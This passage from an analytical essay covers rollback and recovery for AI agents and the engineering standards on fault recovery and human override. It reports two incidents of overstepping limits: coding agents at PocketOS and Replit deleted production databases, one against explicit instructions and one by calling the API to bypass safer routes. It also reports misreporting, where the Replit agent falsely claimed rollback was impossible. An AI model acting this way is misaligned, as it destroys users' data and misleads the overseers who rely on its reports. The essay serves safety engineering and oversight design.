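PocketOS recovered its data, although some reports say it lost three months' worth, as Crane believed when he wrote his post. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane announced the recovery that Sunday and credited Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, with getting the data back within 30 minutes. Cooper confirmed this, counting from when he and Crane made contact. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, wrote for Railway that the customer was back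 "with all their data", and Tom's Hardware also describes the recovery as apparently complete. The incident therefore caused about two days of disruption rather than the permanent loss of three months of records. PocketOS had gone back to work on the old copy in the meantime, so it would still have had to merge any new bookings into the recovered database.

Railway could recover the data because it keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case a data centre fails. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion request also marked the ordinary backups as deleted, so they looked unavailable. PocketOS could not restore the data itself and did not know whether anyone could. The deletion is R3 under Waghmare and Sufi's Reversibility Classes because recovery depended on a person at another company.

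Railway already delayed volume deletions made through its website by 48 hours, so that users could undo them. The agent used an older route without this delay. A week later, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same delay for deletions made through the API, and Abdelwahab says that Railway also delays deleting the backups.

The delay doesn't cover commands run inside the database. In May, a Railway customer, docrocket-mad, asked for the same help in the forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, after a database command had destroyed an active business's tables. The accepted answer was that the volume was intact, so Railway had nothing to restore unless the customer had made backups. Nothing in the thread suggests that an agent ran the command, but an agent with access to a database could.

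When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This fits the sequence of events, but a language model composes such an explanation afterwards, and it may not describe how the model chose the command. The agent also listed the safety rules it had broken, but these were text in its instructions and could not block the request.

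### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent was also wrong about whether a deletion could be reversed. The software investor Jason Lemkin was using the agent to build an application on Replit, which hosts and runs its users' programs. According to his posts on X, the agent deleted his production database, with records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to change nothing.

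The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every earlier version of the database and that Replit's rollback did not work for databases. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it restored his data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones.

If Lemkin had believed the agent's claim that rollback was impossible, he might have abandoned the data or started re-entering it by hand, and a later rollback would have erased that work. The opposite mistake would be worse, because an agent operating on the false assumption that a rollback exists may make a deletion it would otherwise have avoided. Users and agents should therefore check whether rollback is available with the system that holds the saved copies, ideally before the change.

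### How STRATUS undoes a failed repair

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of AI agents that repairs failures in cloud services without human help. A detection agent and a diagnosis agent can only read information about the service. A mitigation agent plans and carries out repairs, and an undo agent reverses any repair that makes things worse.

To decide whether things have become worse, STRATUS gives each state s of the service a severity:

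μ(s) = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

A is the number of active alerts, V is the number of broken service guarantees, and L is the number of unhealthy machines. The positive weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each count matters. If the whole service is down, the severity is infinite.

Each attempted repair is a transaction:

1. The mitigation agent records the current state as a checkpoint.
2. It runs at most 20 commands. For every command that changes something, STRATUS adds an entry to a stack, with the command and the earlier state of whatever it changed.
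3. The agent measures the severity again. If the service has not crashed and the severity is no higher than at the checkpoint, the transaction commits and the changes stay.
4. Otherwise the transaction aborts. The undo agent works down the stack from the newest entry to the oldest and restores each earlier state.

After an abort, the mitigation agent can retry with a different plan up to nine times. The undo agent follows the stack mechanically, so its success does not depend on a language model's judgement.

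STRATUS handles improvised plans by preparing an undo for each kind of command instead of each plan. It rejects any command that can't be undone or replaces it with one that can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues tested it on Kubernetes, a platform where operators describe the state they want and the software works towards it. Operators can often undo a change there by resubmitting the old description.

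The safety property they aim for is called Transactional No-Regression. If b is the severity when the detection agent first finds the failure, then

μ(s) ≤ b for every state s outside a transaction.

The proof is by induction. The severity starts at b, and reading information doesn't change it. A transaction that commits leaves the severity no higher than before, and one that aborts returns the service to its earlier state. The severity therefore never exceeds b between transactions.

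This conclusion depends on assumptions:

- **Only one agent can change the service at a time.** STRATUS enforces this with a lock.
- **Undo restores the checkpoint exactly.** Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to achieve for an application's own data and for effects on outside systems.
- **Each transaction has a maximum length.** The proof doesn't need this, but it limits how long one agent can hold the lock.

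The property also says nothing about what happens during a transaction. Chen and colleagues give these examples:

| Repair | Severity during the transaction | Decision | Severity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move programs off a faulty machine | 12, then 18, then 9 | Commit | 9 |
| Upgrade a program in stages | 15, then 22, then 11 | Commit | 11 |
| Install a bad version | 15, then 24, then 30 | Abort | 15 |

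In the last example, the severity doubles before the undo agent brings it back to 15. The higher values count as hidden in the proof because the other agents do not see them, but customers use the service throughout. If the repair shuts down a payment service for a minute, payments attempted during that minute fail whether or not the transaction commits.

The proof also assumes that only the agents change the service, but a real failure can spread while the agent is working, and the severity then rises even if the repair was sound. The lock doesn't stop an engineer from making a change by hand either, so an undo might erase that engineer's later work.

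The severity score can also miss harm. If all three weights are 1, a service with ten alerts and two broken guarantees scores 12. A repair that clears six alerts but breaks three more guarantees lowers the score to 9, so STRATUS commits it, although more customers now get worse service than they were promised. Deleting a table that no program will need for a month would not change the score.

### What undo added to the repairs

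Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on AIOpsLab and ITBench, two benchmarks in which agents try to fix faults introduced into simulated cloud services. Using GPT-4o, STRATUS solved nine of AIOpsLab's 13 repair problems, and the best competing agent solved six. STRATUS solved 50% of ITBench's 18 repair problems, compared with 9.2% for the benchmark's own agent.

They then removed parts of the system and repeated the AIOpsLab test:

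| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Undo after a failed repair, then retry | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds |
| Retry without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |

Retrying without restoring the state solved one more problem than a single attempt, while retrying from a restored state solved seven more. Chen and colleagues explain that failed repairs usually damage the service further, so the next attempt starts from a worse state.

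This is good evidence that undo helps an agent repair things, but it comes from only 13 problems and a model from 2024. A newer model might fix more of them at the first attempt, so undo would help less. GPT-4o-mini, a weak model, gained little. With it, the full system solved only three of the 13 problems and took about an hour on each.

The ITBench result is less convincing. In eight of those problems, the fault disappeared when STRATUS restarted the affected programs, because the benchmark did not put it back. A wrong setting or broken hardware would still be there after a restart.

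The retries are also a concern on a live system. STRATUS retried at least five times in more than 30% of the AIOpsLab problems. Those services were simulated, but on a live system each failed attempt would affect real customers.

### Restoring the agent does not restore the world

Many tools for building agents can return an agent to an earlier point in its work. This restores the agent's memory, and sometimes its files, but does not undo its other changes.

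*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves a checkpoint each time the agent makes a decision, recording the agent's context (the text it is working from) and the changes to its working files. If the agent concludes that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what it has learned. AgentRewind restores the context and the files together, then adds the note so that the agent doesn't repeat its mistake.

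On 82 long engineering tasks, agents using either GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.4 mini succeeded more often when they recovered using AgentRewind than when they carried on from a failed attempt or started over. Zhuang and colleagues also tested a second program that reviewed every action and rejected unsafe ones. With GPT-5.4, agents did much worse under this review than when they carried on from a failed attempt.

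AgentRewind cannot reverse a network request or a change to an outside service. It avoids repeating steps from before the checkpoint by reading their results from a log. But if an agent rents a cloud server after the checkpoint and then rewinds, the server keeps running and costing money, and the agent may rent another unless its note mentions the first.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines a form of the output-commit problem in which a restored agent may repeat an outside effect it no longer remembers. The effect happened twice in all ten trials with a restored agent, and in none of the ten trials without a restore.

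Banks and other services often guard against repeated requests, but they usually recognize a repeat only if it is identical to the first request. An ordinary program can resend the same request, but a language model tends to write a slightly different one, which the service accepts as new. Zheng and colleagues found reports of repeated or leftover effects in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed.

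Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible effects outside the agent. When a restored agent makes a request, a small language model would compare it with the log. If the request means the same as an earlier one, the agent would get the earlier result and the action would not be repeated. If it means something different, the system would block it until someone explicitly approved a new course of action. They had not yet built this system, and the model doing the comparison could make mistakes too. The later *Resume Means Resume* (2026) turns the rules for restoring an agent into a formal specification, tests five frameworks against it and provides a repair.

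### What the tests leave out

Little research on agents addresses recovery. *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works, calls rollback the rarest capability and finds that the works focus more on storing and retrieving information than on governing or repairing it. Some of these works are benchmarks or background theory, which have nothing to roll back, so the imbalance may be smaller among working systems.

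Benchmarks contribute to this neglect. The STRATUS tests on AIOpsLab and ITBench measured the share of problems solved, time, number of steps and cost. An agent that fails and leaves the service untouched gets the same success score as one that fails and deletes the database. An operator choosing an agent for live infrastructure would want to know how often each kind of failure occurs, how bad the damage gets, and whether the agent can reverse it.

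*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) runs each task twice, once normally and once with a fault, to distinguish agents that can't do the task from agents that can't recover from the fault. In the main test, an outside service carries out the agent's request but the confirmation gets lost, so the agent doesn't know whether the change happened.

Without the fault, the agents completed 83.5% of the tasks. When Sah and colleagues introduced the fault into those same runs, the agents recovered correctly in only 46.7% of them. The result depended on how the system handled the missing confirmation:

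| Response to the missing confirmation | Correct recovery, where the agent could do the task | Trials with a duplicate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Send the request again | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Send it again with a key that identifies it as a repeat | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| Consult a journal kept on the agent's side | 43.9% | 51.7% |

The key worked perfectly on the three test services that could recognise it but could not help on services that ignored it. Across all tasks, the advantage of keys was too uneven to be statistically reliable. The journal barely helped because it recorded only what the agent had sent, and the agent had no way to query the service to find out what had happened.

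An agent has to know what it changed before it can reverse the change. For example, if it refunds a payment that never went through, it gives money away. A tool that lets the agent look up the result of an earlier request may therefore be as important as the undo command.

The main test used two small open models, which are far weaker than the agents companies would choose for this work. But Sah and colleagues report that commercial models show the same gap between doing a task and recovering from a fault. Much of the problem also lies in the services and retry rules, so a better model alone would probably not solve it.

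### Keeping the way back out of the agent's reach

The incidents at PocketOS and Replit both support giving control of rollback to something other than the agent. At PocketOS, the agent's token gave it access to the ordinary backups, and the copy that survived was one the deletion request could not destroy. At Replit, the rollback worked even though the agent had said it wouldn't.

An agent shouldn't control the rollback trigger, for the same reason that it shouldn't confirm its own changes to a router. An agent that mistakes production for staging has no reason to start a rollback. AgentRewind leaves the decision to rewind to the agent, and in STRATUS the mitigation agent judges its own repair, though by a fixed formula. Both arrangements suit an agent that knows it is stuck, but neither protects against one that is confidently wrong.

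The saved state must also be stored separately. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) notes that systems such as AgentRewind keep the recovery record inside the running program that wrote it. In the paper's tests, a system that kept everything in one process lost every session in which a fault occurred.

Only a different account, preferably one held by a person, should be able to delete a saved copy early. Restoring can also destroy copies. On Railway, restoring an old backup removes every newer one, so an agent that restored the wrong backup could lose a better one. Railway limits the damage by keeping the previous volume and waiting for someone to approve the change.

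Suppose a hospital lets an agent manage its booking database. A small recovery service could stand between the agent and the database, as Cordon stands between an agent and its tools. Before passing on a command that changes data, the service saves a copy of the affected data in an account the agent can't access. It then monitors the bookings and restores the data if too many lookups fail. The agent can request a rollback, but it can't cancel one or turn off the checks.

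The engineers can test this arrangement by trying to delete the saved copy with every credential the agent could find, including old tokens in unrelated files. They should try this through the API as well as through the tools they gave the agent. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's newer connection for agents, which offers only a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens, and claims that an agent using it can't "go rogue". But the PocketOS agent bypassed the safer routes by calling the API directly, so the token itself has to be limited. Crane likewise argues that instructions to a model are only advice and that the hosting company has to enforce the limits.

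A separate recovery service needs enough authority to overwrite the database, so a fault in it, or an attacker who takes control of it, could do as much damage as the agent. It also has less information than the agent about why a change was made, and may reverse a good one. Having a second AI agent decide when to roll back is of limited help, especially if both agents run the same model and tend to miss the same problems. A fixed rule, such as a limit on failed lookups, is cruder but easier to test.

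A sensible compromise is to have both kinds of undo. The agent can use its own undo, as in STRATUS, to back out of a failed attempt within seconds. The independent rollback covers cases where the agent doesn't detect that anything is wrong. POLAR, the gate that scores the recovery path before each action, would work with both, but a high score doesn't prove that a saved copy exists.

### Whether rollback makes users careless

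Chan and colleagues, in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), support building rollback for agents but warn that users who know they can undo an agent's mistakes have less reason to watch what it does.

Rollback can lead a company to stop monitoring its agent. Suppose a company pays an engineer €200 a day to monitor its agent, which lowers the daily chance of a serious mistake from 2% to 1%. Without rollback, a mistake costs €50,000, so monitoring saves an average of €500 a day and is worth paying for. If rollback cuts the cost of a mistake to €5,000, monitoring saves only €50 a day, so the company stops paying for it.

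The company is right to stop if it bears all the costs, because its average daily loss, including the cost of the engineer, falls from €700 to €100. But suppose each mistake also exposes customers' private records, which does them €30,000 of harm that no rollback can reverse. Mistakes are now twice as common, so the customers' average loss doubles from €300 to €600 a day.

The objection is therefore strongest where the remaining harm falls on other people. One response is to make the company pay for that harm. If it faces a €30,000 liability on top of its own €5,000 cost, monitoring saves it an average of €350 a day, so it again has a reason to pay the engineer. This works only if someone can detect the harm and trace it to the agent, and if the company has the money to pay.

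An operator can also give users a reason to prevent mistakes, for example by requiring a report after every rollback and revoking an agent's permission to act alone if it causes three rollbacks in a month. A user who wants to keep the agent's permissions may then avoid starting a needed rollback, so the monthly limit should count only rollbacks that start automatically.

Another reply is that people would not monitor a fast agent well even without rollback. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and an engineer watching the screen might not have stopped it. A user who monitors less because of rollback loses little protection against mistakes that monitoring could not have prevented.

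There is little direct evidence on how rollback changes people's behaviour. DORA, Google's research programme on software teams, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals for its 2025 report on AI-assisted development. AI use had a stronger positive link with team performance in teams that often used the rollback features of their version control. This suggests that frequent rollback is compatible with good work, but well-run teams may be better both at using rollback and at benefiting from AI. The survey also did not measure how closely people watched their agents. Version control restores code, not live data, so teams used to easy rollbacks of code may wrongly expect them from a database.

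## What standards and regulations require

Engineering standards and laws contain many rules about faults, changes and human control, but few mention rollback. Most of the relevant rules impose one of three duties: a system must reach a safe state after a fault, its operator must keep a way to reverse a planned change, or a person must be able to stop or override the system.

Meeting one of these duties doesn't meet the others. Suppose an autonomous system at a waterworks loads a wrong setting and adds too much chlorine. A safety device that shuts the dosing valve protects people from the chlorine, but it leaves the wrong setting in place and the water without disinfectant. A saved copy of the old setting lets engineers return to normal dosing, but a person or a system has to load it first. A stop button keeps the autonomous system from sending more commands, but it doesn't close the valve.

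The rules also differ in legal force, because a standard is only a recommendation unless a law, a regulator or a contract makes it compulsory. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 61508, the basic safety standard for electronic control systems. The foreword to Part 7, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), describes IEC publications as recommendations for international use. According to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), the EU had not listed IEC 61508 among its harmonised standards, the ones it officially links to its product laws. A manufacturer could still cite it when declaring that a product met those laws.

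### Reaching a safe state after a fault

IEC 61508 covers functional safety, which Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, defines as the safety that active electrical and electronic systems achieve by responding to hazardous situations. At the waterworks, such a system might consist of a chlorine sensor, a controller and the valve that the controller shuts. The current edition of the standard, from 2010, has seven parts. Anyone who claims to comply must follow Parts 1 to 4, while the other three give examples and guidance.

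A hazard analysis gives each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, which sets how reliable the function must be. For a function that acts only when something goes wrong, SIL 4 means a chance of failure between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 each time it has to act, according to *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022). Each step down in level allows a chance of failure ten times as high.

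Part 3 of the standard covers software, and its Table A.2 rates design techniques at each level. The relevant techniques are backward recovery, fault correction by artificial intelligence, and dynamic reconfiguration, which means moving a function to whatever equipment still works after a failure.

| Level | Chance of failure each time the function has to act | Backward recovery | AI-based fault correction | Dynamic reconfiguration |
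|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | Recommended | No position | No position |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | Recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | No position | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |

A developer may use a "not recommended" technique but should explain why in the safety plan and get the assessor's agreement.

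Backward recovery is the standard's closest equivalent to rollback. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety of Electrical/Electronic/Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Systems* (2009) reproduces the 2000 edition of Part 7, which explains the method. After detecting a fault, the system resets itself to an earlier internal state that has already passed a consistency check. To make this possible, it must save its state often, either in full or as changes since the last save. After the reset, it must account for everything that happened since the save, using a log of actions, compensation or help from a person.

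Forward recovery changes the current state into one that will become consistent a little later. The 2000 edition considers it suitable for systems that store little data and whose internal state changes fast. It also assumes that the system can impose part of its state on its surroundings. For example, if a fault corrupts the flow figure in a pump controller's memory, the controller could discard the figure, set the pump to a fixed speed and remeasure the flow once it settles.

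The 2010 edition dropped forward recovery from the list and renumbered the remaining techniques. Backward recovery is clause C.3.7 in the 2000 edition of Part 7 and C.3.6 in the current one.

The standard's support for backward recovery weakens as the required reliability rises. Table A.2 gives no reason, but it lists stateless design as an alternative and rates it more highly at the upper levels. Stateless software keeps little or no memory of the past. For example, a shut-off function that only compares the current chlorine reading with a limit has no earlier state to restore and no saved copy that could be corrupt or out of date. Its developer therefore doesn't have to prove that a rollback works.

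At SIL 3 and 4, the standard favours graceful degradation, in which a system drops its less important functions to keep the critical ones running. The waterworks controller might stop recording its measurements so that it can go on controlling the valve.

CASS (2023), a guide for assessing software against IEC 61508, also lists retry and fault recovery among its objectives at SIL 4. Retry means running the same code again, which can extend to restarting the whole system. The guide leaves this technique out of the evidence assessors should look for, and the current Table A.2 contains no recommendation for or against it at SIL 4. The objective may be left over from the earlier edition.

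The guide includes a form of advance preparation. Software that a developer reuses in a safety function needs a safety manual that defines its safe states and how it handles faults. Assessors also look for tests of every mode of operation and the transitions between modes, including shutdown.

Fault detection has to be fast enough for the process it protects. If excess chlorine reaches the first customer 90 seconds after a fault, a two-minute rollback would restore the right setting too late to protect that customer, but shutting the valve within ten seconds could prevent the exposure. The engineers may want to do both, closing the valve first and rolling back once the danger has passed.

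### When there is no earlier state worth returning to

Suppose the steering computer of a car travelling at 108 km/h (30 metres a second) fails in a bend and restores a state it saved two seconds earlier. The car has since moved 60 metres, so the saved steering angle suits a stretch of road behind it. The computer can safely reload its program and fixed settings, but it must measure speed and position again. It can then slow the car and stop it out of traffic, somewhere the car has not been before.

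An aircraft has even fewer options, because it can't stop in the air. Its computers have to keep it flying, perhaps with reduced functions, until it lands.

| System and fault | Returning to the previous state | Reaching a safe state |
|---|---|---|
| A router has a bad configuration | Usually works, if the old configuration still suits the network | Switching the router off may itself cut off an emergency service |
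| A chemical reactor overheats | Restoring the old settings doesn't cool it | Shut it down |
| A car's steering computer fails in a bend | The old position and speed no longer apply | Slow down and stop out of traffic |
| An aircraft's flight computer fails | The old position and speed no longer apply | None until it lands, so the remaining computers must keep control |

Software for systems with a safe state therefore differs from software for systems without one. The 2000 edition of Part 7 gives different advice for each on diverse programming, where several independently written programs do the same calculation. If a safe state exists, the designer can require all the programs to agree and send the system to the safe state if they don't. If none exists, the system has to choose an answer, for example by going with the majority, taking the middle value or briefly freezing its output. If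 three programs calculate an aircraft's height as 3,000, 3,010 and 9,000 metres, the system can use the middle value, 3,010, and the aircraft can keep flying.

Car makers use ISO 26262, a version of IEC 61508 for road vehicles, and its Part 6 covers software. Clause 7.4.12 of the 2018 edition requires mechanisms for detecting and handling errors, depending on what the safety analysis finds. A note gives examples of error handling, including switching a function off to reach a safe state, backward recovery, forward recovery and graceful degradation. Notes in ISO standards don't impose requirements, so a developer who follows the standard must handle the error but doesn't have to use rollback.

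NASA's rules are more specific. NPR 7150.2D, the edition that took effect in 2022, binds the agency's own projects, and its contractors where their contracts include it. Under requirement SWE-134, safety-critical software must start and restart in a known safe state. It must detect accidental changes to its memory and recover to a known safe state. It must also respond to abnormal conditions in time to prevent a hazard, and check the prerequisites of a safety-critical command before carrying it out.

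A known safe state can differ from the system's previous state. A spacecraft may be right to abandon its task, turn its solar panels to the Sun and wait for instructions. But "known" and "safe" are separate conditions, as the loss of STEREO-B after its timer reset showed.

The prerequisite check could cover whether a rollback has been prepared, but the rule doesn't require this. A project could comply by confirming only that a valve has power before opening it.

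### AI that corrects faults

Part 7's description of AI-based fault correction predates modern machine learning. The references in the 2000 edition date from 1986 and 1989, and the text assumes that developers can derive an AI system's rules from the specification and check them against it, but nobody can check a language model that way. *AI at work* (2021) notes that Part 7 nevertheless describes AI as a very efficient way to predict and correct faults, while Table A.2 gives no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1.

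People who work with the standard disagree about how much it restricts AI. Lundteigen writes that the 2010 edition does not permit AI, basing this on the qualities expected of safety software, such as a correct specification, simplicity and predictable behaviour. An AI system is specified only implicitly, through its training data, and reviewers can't inspect what it has learned as they would inspect ordinary code.

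Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, read the table more narrowly. They think it advises against using AI to react to faults in the control system because this would make the system unpredictable. They regard AI that performs the control function itself as a feature, not a reaction to a fault, and would allow for its errors by assigning it part of the failure rate that the SIL permits.

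The narrower reading of Table A.2 seems better, since the entry covers only fault correction and doesn't ban even that. But an agent like STRATUS, which diagnoses a failure and devises a repair, would still be doing what the table advises against if it repaired a safety system at SIL 2 or above.

Evidence of reliability would also be hard to collect. Braband and Schäbe estimate that a developer relying on past operation would need 3 million hours without a failure for SIL 1, and 300 million for SIL 4. The SIL 4 requirement is about 34,000 years of operation, or 34 years for a thousand copies running continuously. Changing the model could put the earlier evidence in doubt.

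None of this applies to a hospital's booking database unless the database performs a safety function. But under CASS, a program that performs both safety and ordinary functions counts as safety-related as a whole, unless its design keeps faults in the ordinary part from affecting the safety part. If the waterworks gave one agent control of both its billing records and its chlorine shut-off, the whole agent could come under the standard.

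The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an unchanged Indian edition of the international report ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, reviews the IEC 61508 techniques one by one. It is a technical report, so it imposes no requirements. Its Annex A covers AI that can meet the existing safety standards. According to the report, backward recovery (returning to an earlier saved state and trying again) is possible in principle for such AI if there is enough storage. The report also identifies a benefit, since the input will have changed slightly by the second attempt and the AI may give a better answer. The second answer may also be worse, so it needs checking as carefully as the first.

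The report describes stateless design as unsuitable for AI, which rules out the alternative that IEC 61508 favours at its highest levels. It allows graceful degradation when the AI becomes less certain of its output. Its other proposals include a supervision function that keeps the system's behaviour within safe limits.

That proposal resembles the "safety bag" in the 2000 edition of Part 7. A safety bag is a separate computer, built to a different specification, that monitors the main one. It checks only that the main computer's actions are safe, which is easier than checking that they are correct. If the main computer is heading for a hazardous state, one of the two computers must return the system to a safe state. At the waterworks, the safety bag would need the maximum chlorine level but not the agent's reason for changing the setting.

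According to the ISO/IEC report, the entries on AI-based fault correction and dynamic reconfiguration are under review for future editions of IEC 61508-3. The report gives a learning robot as an example of dynamic reconfiguration, because learning changes the numbers that determine the robot's behaviour. Lundteigen wrote in July 2026 that work was under way to turn the report into a formal standard (project ISO/IEC TS 22440). Until that work produces an agreed text, a developer can draw on the report's suggestions and the 2010 table, but has to persuade an assessor case by case.

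### Keeping a way back from a planned change

UN Regulation No. 156 contains the most direct rollback rule of any text discussed here. It covers vehicle software updates and binds manufacturers that seek approval in countries that apply it, which include EU members and Japan but not the United States. Under paragraph 7.2.2.1.1, manufacturers must ensure that a vehicle can either restore the previous version or enter a safe state after a failed or interrupted wireless update.

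A car that restores its old software can still be driven, while one that won't start may be in a safe state but leaves its owner stranded. Because the rule allows either outcome, a manufacturer can comply and still use downgrade protection, which may block the old version for security reasons.

The rule covers updates that fail or stop partway. Its wording does not seem to cover an update that installs correctly but contains a bug. If new braking software runs but applies the brakes too late, the installation has still succeeded, so any requirement to correct the software must come from other safety rules.

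The next paragraph, 7.2.2.1.2, allows an update to start only if the vehicle has enough power to finish it, including any power needed to restore the previous version or reach a safe state. Suppose an update takes 40 minutes, restoring the old version takes another 25, and the computers use 300 watts throughout. The update needs 200 watt-hours and the restoration 125. Because the update could fail in its last minute, it should start only if the battery can supply about 325 watt-hours.

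American federal agencies must follow SP 800-53, a catalogue of security measures published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), except for their national security systems. Anyone else may use it voluntarily. In Revision 5, control CM-2(3) requires an organisation to keep previous versions of its baseline configuration to support rollback. NIST's standard selection includes this control for systems where a breach would have a moderate or high impact. CM-3(2) requires the organisation to test and document changes before finalising them.

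CM-2(3) lets the organisation decide how many old versions to keep. A single copy would satisfy it, although the Azure Front Door outage showed that one may not be enough. The control doesn't require the organisation to define what triggers a rollback or to test that it can restore a saved version.

The rules for the North American electricity grid focus on preventing bad changes. CIP-010-4, a binding standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), requires companies to record a baseline configuration for their more important control systems and to authorise changes that depart from it. Before such a change, companies must identify which security measures it could affect, and afterwards they must check that those measures still work. For the most critical systems, they must also test the change beforehand where technically feasible. NERC adopted a fifth version in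 2024 to suit virtual machines, so companies need to check which version applies to them.

CIP-010-4 doesn't require a company to prepare a way to undo a change. A companion standard, CIP-009-6, requires recovery plans and backups of the information needed to carry them out. Companies must test those plans at least once every 15 months. These disaster recovery plans help after a bad change has disabled a control system, but carrying them out may take far longer than restoring one setting.

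Financial firms in the EU have a clearer duty to plan for failed changes. Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774 and the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which it supplements, have applied since January 2025. Article 17 of the Delegated Regulation covers changes to software, hardware and security settings. Under paragraph 1(e), a firm must identify fallback procedures, including how to abort a change or recover from one that failed, and the people responsible for them.

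Article 17 also requires the people who approve a change to be independent of those who request it or carry it out. A bank would struggle to meet this requirement if an AI agent proposed, approved and installed its own changes. But the article doesn't require the fallback to start automatically. If the agent made a bad change at 3 a.m., the fallback could be a written procedure that nobody starts until staff arrive at work.

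In a process plant, changing a safety function often starts with a new hazard assessment. Lundteigen gives the example of a setpoint, such as the chlorine level at which a valve shuts, where a change may mean revising the original assessment. While a safety function is out of service, the operator must have other protective measures in place and monitor them. An autonomous system that adjusted the setpoint ten times a day could hardly meet these requirements, even with excellent rollback.

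These texts contain little about testing the rollback itself, and a few successful rehearsals are weak evidence that it works. The 2000 edition of Part 7 requires about 300 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that reused software fails less than once in 100 runs. By the same arithmetic, a rollback that fails 22% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 12 monthly rehearsals in a row (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). A year of successful monthly rehearsals therefore shows only that the failure rate is probably below 22%.

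Operators can get more evidence from simple rollbacks that run often, such as restoring a router's configuration. For a rollback of a whole database, 300 realistic rehearsals may be impractical, so the operator needs a second protection that doesn't depend on the rollback.

### Letting a person stop or override the system

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Paragraph 4(d) requires that the people overseeing a system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. Paragraph 4(e) requires that they be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

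An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. The listed uses include safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. An agent that controls the chlorine dose would probably qualify, but one that adjusts an online shop's servers probably would not, even if its mistakes were expensive.

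The power to "reverse the output" of an AI system, in Article 14 of the EU AI Act, may be narrower than rollback. If a system recommends a higher chlorine dose, a supervisor can reverse that output by choosing a lower one. If the system has already changed the dose, the supervisor can send the opposite command but can't remove the chlorine from water that has left the plant. Article 14 doesn't expressly require the provider to save the old settings or make every effect reversible.

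A stop can also interfere with a rollback. For example, a supervisor might press stop when an agent has changed the settings on five of 12 pumps. If the button freezes everything, the pumps are left running on a mix of old and new settings that perhaps nobody has tested. The button should stop the agent from starting anything new but let a prepared rollback finish. Article 14 supports this design, since it requires a halt in a safe state.

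To guard against mistaken intervention, NASA's SWE-134 requires an operator to take at least two independent actions to override a function of safety-critical software. This makes sense when the override turns off a protection. An emergency stop usually needs to work with a single action, so designers should keep the two controls separate.

Safety engineers may require less of software if a person can override it. Braband and Schäbe suggest that an assistance system normally needs no safety integrity level (SIL) if a person can always override it. To meet that condition, the person must have enough time to intervene. A driver holding the wheel may be able to correct a gentle steering error, but an engineer would have had only nine seconds to override the PocketOS deletion.

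Recent government guidance on AI agents emphasises reversibility more than the older laws do, but it isn't binding. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from January 2026, treats the reversibility of an agent's actions as a factor in judging its risk, and suggests human approval for irreversible ones. The joint guidance from CISA and its partner agencies in May 2026 prioritises reversibility over efficiency. Guidance from CISA and other agencies in December 2025 on AI in industrial control systems emphasises human oversight and ways for AI to fail without disrupting the plant, which relates more to the duty to reach a safe state than to reversibility.

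### What each text requires

| Text | Who must follow it | What must be restorable | Must the rollback be tested? | Must it start automatically? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (2010) | Nobody, unless a law, regulator or contract requires it | A safe state; backward recovery is optional | Safety functions must be tested, including any rollback they use | Safety functions normally act automatically, but need not use rollback |
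| ISO 26262-6 (2018) | As for IEC 61508, in the car industry | A safe state or continued safe operation; recovery is one option | Only if it is part of a safety mechanism | Depends on the mechanism |
| NPR 7150.2D | NASA projects, and contractors where the contract says so | A known safe state | Only if it guards against a hazard | Yes for recovery from altered memory, but to a safe state |
| UN Regulation 156 | Vehicle manufacturers seeking approval in countries that apply it | The previous version or a safe state | The manufacturer must show that the vehicle complies; no schedule for later tests | Not specified |
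| NIST SP 800-53, Revision 5 | US federal agencies, apart from national security systems | Previous baseline configurations, for moderate- and high-impact systems | Changes must be tested; no specific test of the rollback | No |
| CIP-010-4 and CIP-009-6 | Owners and operators of important North American grid systems | Control systems, through recovery plans | Recovery plans at least every 15 months | No |
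| Regulation (EU) 2024/1774 | EU financial firms | Service after a failed change, through fallback procedures | Changes must be tested; Article 17 has no specific test of the fallback | No |
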